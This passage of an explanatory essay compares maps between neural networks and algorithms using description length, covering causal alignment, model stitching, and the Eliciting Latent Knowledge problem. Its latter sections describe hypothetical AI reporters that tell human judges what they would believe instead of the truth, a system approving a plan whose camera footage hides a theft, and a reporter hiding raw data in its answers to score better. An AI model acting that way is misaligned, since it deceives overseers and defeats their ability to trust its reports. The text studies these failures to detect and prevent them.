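For the third algorithm, which copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. According to the theorem, a perfect map exists here too. A map trained on only 1,000 examples got over 99% of them right, but with 1.28 million training examples, accuracy on those examples never exceeded 55%. The map was apparently large enough to memorise the answers in the smaller set but not the larger one.

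The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and later says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a nonlinear map the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

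The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. Training therefore reduces how complex the map needs to be, as we would expect if the network gradually learns to do computation that the map was doing.

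An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this explanation. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, no map worked for the randomly initialised model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. The random model's map had apparently learned facts about particular names.

### Does a two-part code solve the dilemma?

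Sutter and colleagues call their conclusion the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps can miss information that a network uses. For example, researchers have found that some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. But if maps are unrestricted, they can find any algorithm in any network. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they advise researchers to decide case by case.

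A two-part code counts a bit spent describing the map the same as a bit spent correcting its errors. If a map gets 80% of yes-or-no answers right and its errors are spread evenly, correcting them takes 0.72 bits per answer. This saves 0.28 bits per answer compared with sending the answers directly at one bit each, so the map is worth sending only if its description takes fewer bits than it saves in total.

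But researchers train an alignment map to reproduce the simple model (the algorithm) from the complicated one (the network). As with the button box and the ocean tides, a short code in this direction is weak evidence, and the map for a random network probably just contains the algorithm. So we have to measure the saving again, relative to a network that contains nothing relevant.

### Counting the bits in a trained map

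A trained map is a long list of numbers, and it isn't obvious how many bits to count for each. Writing every number in full would make the description far too long, since most of the digits don't matter. A prequential code avoids this problem by counting the bits needed to encode the data using the predictions the map makes as it learns. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied this idea to probes, which are small models trained to read some property from a network's activations.

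The sender and receiver both have the network and the inputs, and the sender transmits the correct answers in blocks. The sender encodes the first block using uniform probabilities, which takes 1 bit per yes-or-no answer. Both sides train a map on the first block in exactly the same way, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the second. They retrain on both blocks to encode the third, and so on. The receiver can reconstruct every map by repeating the training, so the sender never has to transmit the maps' weights.

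Suppose we compare a linear map with an eight-layer map on a trained network, and the results are as follows:

| Answers already seen | Answers in the next block | Linear map (bits) | Eight-layer map (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 80 | 190 |
| 400 | 400 | 140 | 280 |
| 800 | 800 | 264 | 80 |
| Total for 1,600 answers | | 634 | 750 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 512 | 32 |
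| Total for 3,200 answers | | 1,146 | 782 |

The eight-layer map ends up far more accurate than the linear map but takes longer to learn. The code length includes the extra bits needed for poor predictions during learning, which is how it penalizes complexity. These extra bits come to about 120 for the linear map and about 720 for the eight-layer map, compared with using each map at its final accuracy from the start.

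The linear map gives the shorter total description with 1,600 answers but not with 3,200, and the order changes at about 2,000. In the circular building, the size of the new survey determined how much data there was to encode. Here the researcher can generate interventions at will, and Sutter and colleagues used 1.28 million to train each map in the first task. With enough interventions, the description length of any learnable map becomes negligible compared with that of the data, and the most accurate map gives the shortest total. Description length therefore fixes how to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, but the researcher still has to decide how much data to count.

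Now suppose we repeat the test on a randomly initialised copy of the network, and encoding the 3,200 answers takes 3,200 bits with the linear map and 790 with the eight-layer map. With linear maps, the trained network saves 2,054 bits compared with the random one. If we instead compare the best code for each network, it saves only 8, because an algorithm this simple takes few bits to learn from scratch. The larger saving seems to be better evidence that the network runs the algorithm, but it depends on the assumption that networks store variables linearly, which researchers dispute.

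The experiment with unseen names suggests a better use of the code. If each block used new names, the map for the random network would presumably still need about 1 bit per answer, while the map for the trained network would need less. The difference in code length would then be large even if the maps were not restricted to linear ones. But the researcher has to know in advance that a map might memorise names.

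### Stitching two networks together

A similar method, model stitching, compares two networks. It joins the early layers of one, the sender, to the late layers of the other, the receiver, through a small trainable layer called the stitch, which is usually a linear map plus a constant. The researcher freezes both networks, trains only the stitch, and compares the stitched network's accuracy with the receiver's.

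In the bridge problem, the sender's activations correspond to the new states, the stitch to φ, and the receiver's late layers to the old utility function U, so the stitched network computes U∘φ. Researchers usually train the stitch on correct answers, but an agent translating its goal doesn't have them.

Andrea Vedaldi and Karel Lenc introduced stitching in 2015. In 2021, Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak used it to compare networks of the same design that started from different random weights or were trained differently. They took successful stitching as a sign that the networks had learned similar representations. *Model Stitching* extended the method to layers of different shapes.

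Later results undermine that interpretation. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale images and another to recognise patches of colour that contained no shapes. They stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the stitch to turn each colour into a digit. The digit network alone classified 99.0% of digits correctly, and the stitched network classified 100% of colours correctly wherever they placed the stitch.

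They also replaced the sender with random noise that had one cluster per class, and repeated the tests with larger networks. The table gives the accuracy of stitches at four depths. The "stylised" network was trained on images with altered textures, so it had to rely on shape.

| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Final layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs into stylised images | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
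| Stylised images into photographs | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Photographs into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into photographs | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

Clustered noise beat the baseline from the third block on, and a network for photographs worked with the last layer of a network for birdsong. Smith and colleagues think this is mainly because both sides have well-separated clusters, which a linear map can match regardless of what the clusters represent. Accuracy fell when they made the noise clusters overlap more.

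These stitches would pass a description-length test. In the handwritten-digit version, the noise had ten clusters and 60,000 samples, so writing out the class of every sample takes about 199,000 bits. There are 10! ways to match ten clusters with ten classes, so specifying the right one takes only 22 bits. The short description correctly shows that the clusters correspond to the classes, since the experimenters made them that way, but it doesn't show that the noise contains anything about the shapes of digits. A goal that depended on those shapes would lose its meaning when translated.

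Another of their experiments produces the same kind of tie as the button box. They cut a digit network in two and stitched it back together, but trained the stitch on shifted labels, so that an image of a 7 should produce the answer "8". In the later layers, the stitched network worked as well as the original, and other shifts worked too. Only the labels distinguish these matchings. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) mentions the view that comparisons of networks shouldn't penalise symmetries such as rotations, because they don't change the information in a representation. That is reasonable for measuring similarity, but a rotation that swaps two classes can reverse a goal.

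### Using inputs that the sender can't tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training image, they adjust random noise until it produces nearly the same activations in the sender as the image does. They train the stitch on these artificial inputs and test it on ordinary images. If the two networks rely on the same features, the receiver should also treat each artificial input much like the real image it was matched to.

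For this to work, the training has to use the receiver's own reaction to each artificial input. Athanasiadis and colleagues distinguish several targets for a stitch:

- the correct labels;
- the receiver's output for the same input;
- the receiver's activations for the same input, at the point of the stitch or in all the later layers as well.

Using correct labels as targets can't reveal a difference, because the sender's activations and the label are nearly the same for the real and artificial images. The other targets make a colour-based sender easier to detect. An artificial input for it might have the right background colour but no readable digit, and a receiver that looks for digits would respond to it differently than to the original.

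In experiments on small images, this test corrected the misleading results that Smith and colleagues had reported. It also showed that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

The test is more a check on the two models than on the stitch. If two situations produce the same new state but different old states, no function from new states to old ones can map both correctly. An agent could look for this before comparing bridges if its old and new models can both interpret the same observations. The test doesn't help with the shifted labels, because the sender and receiver are parts of the same network and ignore the same details. The receiver's reactions would rule out the shift, but the tie would remain for an agent without such reactions to compare.

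The opposite failure is also possible. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) notes that a stitch can succeed while ignoring natural variation in the receiver's activations. It may produce only one typical activation per class, which is enough to get the right label but loses any finer distinction that an old goal depended on.

### Choosing between two stitches

With a prequential code, we can compare two kinds of stitch, such as a linear layer and a small nonlinear network:

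1. Before training, fix the two networks, the place of the stitch, the training procedure, and the target that the stitch should predict.
2. Choose the inputs, put them in random order, and cut them into blocks that grow in size.
3. For each kind of stitch, train on the blocks so far, add up the bits for the next block, and continue to the end.
4. Repeat this with several random starting weights and orders, and average the totals.
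5. Do the same with a randomly initialised sender, to find out how much the stitch can learn without help.
6. Prefer the kind with the shorter total only if its lead is larger than the variation between repetitions.

The total approximates the code length of a weighted mixture of all stitches of one kind. As with Solomonoff's predictors, the mixture's code is never longer than the two-part code for any single stitch in it. A stitch trained by gradient descent is a substitute for the mixture that takes less compute, but its total can be longer.

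The procedure therefore compares kinds of stitch, each paired with a training method. It doesn't choose between two finished stitches of the same kind, such as one that sends each 7 to "7" and one that sends it to "8". If both kinds of stitch train equally well on either set of labels, their totals will be equal.

One weakness of this method is that its results depend partly on luck in training. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the smallest randomly initialised language model, the error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. Stopping at step 5,000 would have made the map look nearly useless. For one of five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, they found no alignment even with complex maps, and they suspect the training was at fault. A measured total description length is only an upper bound on the shortest code, so a kind of map can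 lose the comparison because the optimiser failed to find its best member.

The design of the map also acts as a hidden reference machine, as network depth did for image translation. Activations in the 410-million-parameter model have 1,024 coordinates, so a rotation of them has 523,776 free parameters. A layer of the nonlinear map has about 132,000 parameters if it contains two small networks with 64 hidden units each, as is usual for reversible networks. By parameter count, a one-layer nonlinear map is therefore simpler than a linear one. A prequential code doesn't count parameters, but what a map learns quickly still depends on its design and starting weights.

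The choice of inputs can matter more than either. In another test by Smith and colleagues, each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0. A network that had learned only colours and one that had learned only shapes both worked when stitched into a digit network. On these images, the two stitches can be equally accurate and have equally short descriptions, even though one translates "the digit 0" as "a red background". Images of sevens on a red background would distinguish the two stitches, but the person choosing the inputs has to think of including them.

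## A translator and an imitator of the human judge

For some models, nobody knows the right answers for the inputs that would separate a good map from a bad one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem of this kind, and in some of its counterexamples the shortest map is the wrong one. Latent knowledge here means information that a trained model uses to make its predictions but leaves out of its output.

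### Two reporters for one vault

A computer system protects a diamond by controlling the machinery of a vault. It considers many plans, and a trained model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show under each one. People judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage they like. Suppose one plan lets a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens. People would approve this plan because the footage looks perfect. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that footage unless its internal state somehow reflected the photograph.

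The designers therefore train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault from the predictor's internal state. The predictor is M1, people's understanding of the vault is M0, and the reporter contains the bridge φ. People can label training examples only when they are sure what happened, such as when any tampering was obvious.

At least two reporters could get all of these examples right:

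- The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's state that correspond to human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the footage, including the forecast footage. It computes what a person would believe after seeing them and reports that belief.

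With the photograph in place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

The training data can't favour the translator, and labelling mistakes favour the simulator because it reproduces them. Better labels help only up to a point. If someone planned the tampering in secret and then labelled the result, those labels would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that simulates a person who checks for every trick people could think of would still get the labels right, and would fail only on tricks that no person understands.

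### A map that fits the footage too well

Christiano and colleagues say that de Blanc's method would choose the wrong map here, and a small example shows how. In it, M1 has three states: the diamond is safe, a thief has replaced it with a clumsy photograph, or a thief has replaced it with a flawless one. The camera shows a seam only if the photograph is clumsy. M0 has two states, "there" and "gone", and people expect to see a seam whenever the diamond is gone. The only action, waiting, changes nothing.

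| Map | Safe | Clumsy photograph | Flawless photograph | False readings | De Blanc's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | there | gone | gone | 1 | infinite |
| Simulator | there | gone | there | 0 | 2 bits |

The translator sends the flawless photograph to "gone", a state in which M0 gives a clean picture zero probability. The simulator has no false readings. Its 2 bits come from the map back, which must split "there" between the two states that look alike. A two-part code that allows corrections also favours the simulator, but only by the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits needed to identify the translator's wrong reading.

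If M0 had a third state, for a diamond replaced without a visible seam, the translator would match exactly and do better on both scores. So the outcome depends on whether people's model includes a state for the deception.

### How long is each reporter?

Penalizing the reporter's length seems like a natural way to favor the translator over the simulator. Even to answer a single question, the simulator needs the whole human model and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, while the translator needs only a definition of each concept it uses in terms of the predictor's variables.

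Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the definitions get longer as the predictor moves further from human concepts. Their example is a world that runs on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, but the simulator needs only the object's behaviour.

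For illustration, suppose there are five kinds of object. The simulator takes 100 bits to describe how each kind behaves and 1,500 bits for drawing conclusions, 2,000 in total. The translator takes 500 bits for looking up patterns, plus one bit for each cell of the square that contains each pattern.

| Size of each pattern | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 cells | 1,000 | 2,000 |
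| 20 × 20 cells | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 100 × 100 cells | 50,500 | 2,000 |

Asking about only one kind of object delays the reversal but doesn't prevent it. The translator then takes 10,500 bits for a large pattern, while the simulator takes no more than before.

The two-part score favors the simulator even more, because it assumes the sender and receiver both already have M0. The simulator then takes only the 1,500 bits for drawing conclusions. It could be even shorter if the predictor already contains a good model of people, since the reporter could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is likely, but they set it aside because the simulator can be the shorter reporter without it.

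They also admit that the example of ever-deeper layers of physics is unrealistic, because the physical world has only finite complexity. They worry more about predictors whose messy internal structure matches no human abstraction. A translator for such a predictor might be very long even if the predictor isn't especially large.

### Counting the predictor's bits as well

So far we have counted only the bits of the map. Christiano and colleagues also propose a penalty that amounts to the full two-part score. It adds the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with to the reporter's own length. A translator works only with predictors that have the structure it relies on. For example, it might decide whether the diamond is present by checking whether two particular variables are equal, which gives nonsense with a predictor that uses those variables for something else. The simulator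 reads only the footage, so it works with any predictor that stores footage in the same way.

In the discussion thread *Prizes for ELK proposals* (eliciting latent knowledge), a reader asked what it means to compress the predictor given the reporter. To do this, the sender transmits the reporter, and the receiver lists every predictor for which that reporter gives plausible answers. The sender then transmits the right predictor's position in the list, which takes 820,000 bits if the list has 2^820,000 entries. The bits that define the translator therefore also help to describe the predictor.

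Suppose the predictor is a large network that takes a million bits to write out, its translator takes 200,000 bits and saves 180,000 on the predictor, and the simulator takes 50,000 bits and saves none. By comparison, the rules of the Game of Life take only 18 bits. Each bit records whether a cell will be alive at the next step, given whether it is alive now and how many live neighbours it has, from zero to eight.

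| Predictor | Reporter | Reporter's bits | Predictor's remaining bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | Translator | 200,000 | 820,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Large network | Simulator | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Large network | Simulator with a copy of the predictor | 1,050,000 | 0 | 1,050,000 |
| Game of Life, large patterns | Translator | 50,500 | 0 | 50,500 |
| Game of Life, large patterns | Simulator | 2,000 | 18 | 2,018 |

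Counting the residual reverses the choice for the large network but not for the Game of Life. No reporter can save more bits than the predictor has, so in the Game of Life a translator that is 48,500 bits longer than the simulator can't make up the difference by saving 18 bits. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a predictor that applies a few simple laws to an enormous number of variables, so its description is short even though translation is complicated.

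A reporter can cheat by using a copy of the predictor. Before each answer, it checks a randomly chosen detail of the predictor against its copy and gives a nonsensical answer if they differ. It therefore works with only one predictor, although it says whatever a person would believe. Like the shorter lookup table for the circular building, it adds as many bits as it saves, so it gains nothing over the plain simulator.

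That balance holds only if map bits and residual bits count equally. If we multiply the residual by 0.8, the plain simulator beats the translator for the large network, and if we multiply it by 1.1, the cheating reporter wins. Christiano and colleagues say the weight between these two terms must be exactly 1, though they leave open how to weigh running time against length.

Nobody can list all the predictors in practice, so one suggestion is to train an alternative predictor to be as simple as possible while the reporter's answers about it still look plausible. The extra complexity of the real predictor over this alternative then serves as a proxy for the residual. The plausibility test has to cover how answers depend on one another, because otherwise the simplest alternative is a predictor that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen.

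One objection to the counterexample is that a predictor based on simple laws also has to describe how the world starts out. To forecast a room with people in it, the predictor needs a lot of information about people, so it can't really be short. Christiano and colleagues don't consider the question settled, but they think this helps the simulator as much as the translator, because a model of what people believe also helps to describe the people in the predictor. The translator would then have to make up for its extra length by shortening the description of everything else.

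### A shorter way to write the translator

The long patterns in the Game of Life may have much shorter descriptions. The sender could replace each pattern with the instruction "find a pattern that moves diagonally under these rules", plus a number that picks the right one if several qualify. If the instruction takes 100 bits and the number takes 30, the translator for five objects takes 1,150 bits, less than the simulator's 2,000. A receiver with unlimited time could rebuild the patterns by searching through all 2^10,000 candidates for each object.

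Christiano and colleagues propose using consistency to compress the reporter. In their example, someone who doesn't know how quarks make up a diamond could specify that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle. A search would then look for an arrangement of quarks that fits these facts. A few facts are enough to identify diamond, so the description needn't include everything people know about it.

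It is hard to limit what the search may return. In the Game of Life, I restricted it to patterns of cells, which excludes the human simulator. For a learned network, the search would have to cover a broad family of functions. The simulator satisfies every fact that people believe about diamonds, so the search could return it instead of the translator. Christiano and colleagues suggest training the restriction on the family along with the reporter, but they don't know whether any short restriction excludes the simulator.

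### Describing the predictor's state

The residual could also count the predictor's states instead of its rules. A reporter would then score well if its answers helped to describe the values of the predictor's variables at a given moment. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu wrote their report, ran a contest for new ideas in early 2022. Several of the prize-winning proposals would train another model to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers.

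Suppose the footage leaves 50 independent yes-or-no questions open, such as whether a thief has tampered with a particular lock, and the true answer to each is "yes" 1% of the time. Each true answer carries 0.08 bits on average, so the translator's 50 answers save about 4 bits per state. The simulator works out its answers from the footage, so they save no bits when the description already includes the footage. After about 12,000 states, the translator's savings offset the 48,500 extra bits in the Game of Life example, no matter how simple the rules are.

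The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample. A third reporter could simulate the person on questions where the person is sure, and use its answers to the open questions to encode raw bits of the predictor's state. Fifty arbitrary answers carry up to 50 bits, twelve times as many as the true answers, and the instructions for this code might make the reporter only a few hundred bits longer than the simulator. By this residual, the third reporter scores better than one that answers truthfully.

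Designers can make such codes harder by requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. But the third reporter can still use facts that nothing else in the scene constrains, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions would fix that extreme case, but not the important case where people can't tell whether tampering has occurred, because the footage is then consistent with either answer.

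Another prize-winning idea was to compress the predictor's state as far as possible while keeping enough information to answer a large set of questions. The compressed state was meant to support honest answers but lack the detail needed to reconstruct the footage. But a compressor could get the shortest code by running the human simulator first and storing only the resulting beliefs. That would discard everything that means nothing to a person, including evidence of a trick the person wouldn't understand. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure that a computer could find such a code in a reasonable time, and expects the best practical compressor to mix translation with imitation.

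### Small steps, running time and several reporters

Some contestants proposed building the translator gradually. The designers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and penalize each reporter only for its difference from the previous one. The first predictor might be simple enough for the translator to be the shortest reporter, and updating the translator at each later step might take fewer bits than switching to the simulator.

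This fails if a predictor acquires a second way of modelling the world. For example, a predictor that tracked whole moving objects in the Game of Life might also begin to track cells. Even if the new method has little influence on the forecasts at first, the translator immediately needs a complete set of definitions for it, and adding a simulator for the new part may take fewer bits than adding those definitions.

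Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalties on running time. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator has to draw its own conclusions in the human model. But if drawing those conclusions is easy, translation is again slower when the predictor is large enough.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator is only one example of a wider problem, and that any reporter that learns to do its own reasoning instead of reading the predictor's state will fail on questions harder than the ones it trained on. This fits the calculations above, where the simulator's weakness was that it gave us no information about the predictor. A penalty aimed specifically at imitating people could therefore miss other short reporters with the same weakness.

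Experimenters have tried the approach on language models, as in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). An experiment tests the argument about length only if the translator is longer than the simulator. This may be hard to arrange with a model trained on human text, because the model could well contain human concepts in a form that is easy to read off.

As a practical measure, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and distrust a plan if any of them reports tampering. In the Game of Life example, a mixture weighted by description length would give the translator almost no weight, because its total is 48,482 bits longer than the simulator's. Under their rule, the translator's warning would be enough to stop the plan. The rule still fails if no reporter detects the tampering, or if training rewards any of them for raising alarms.
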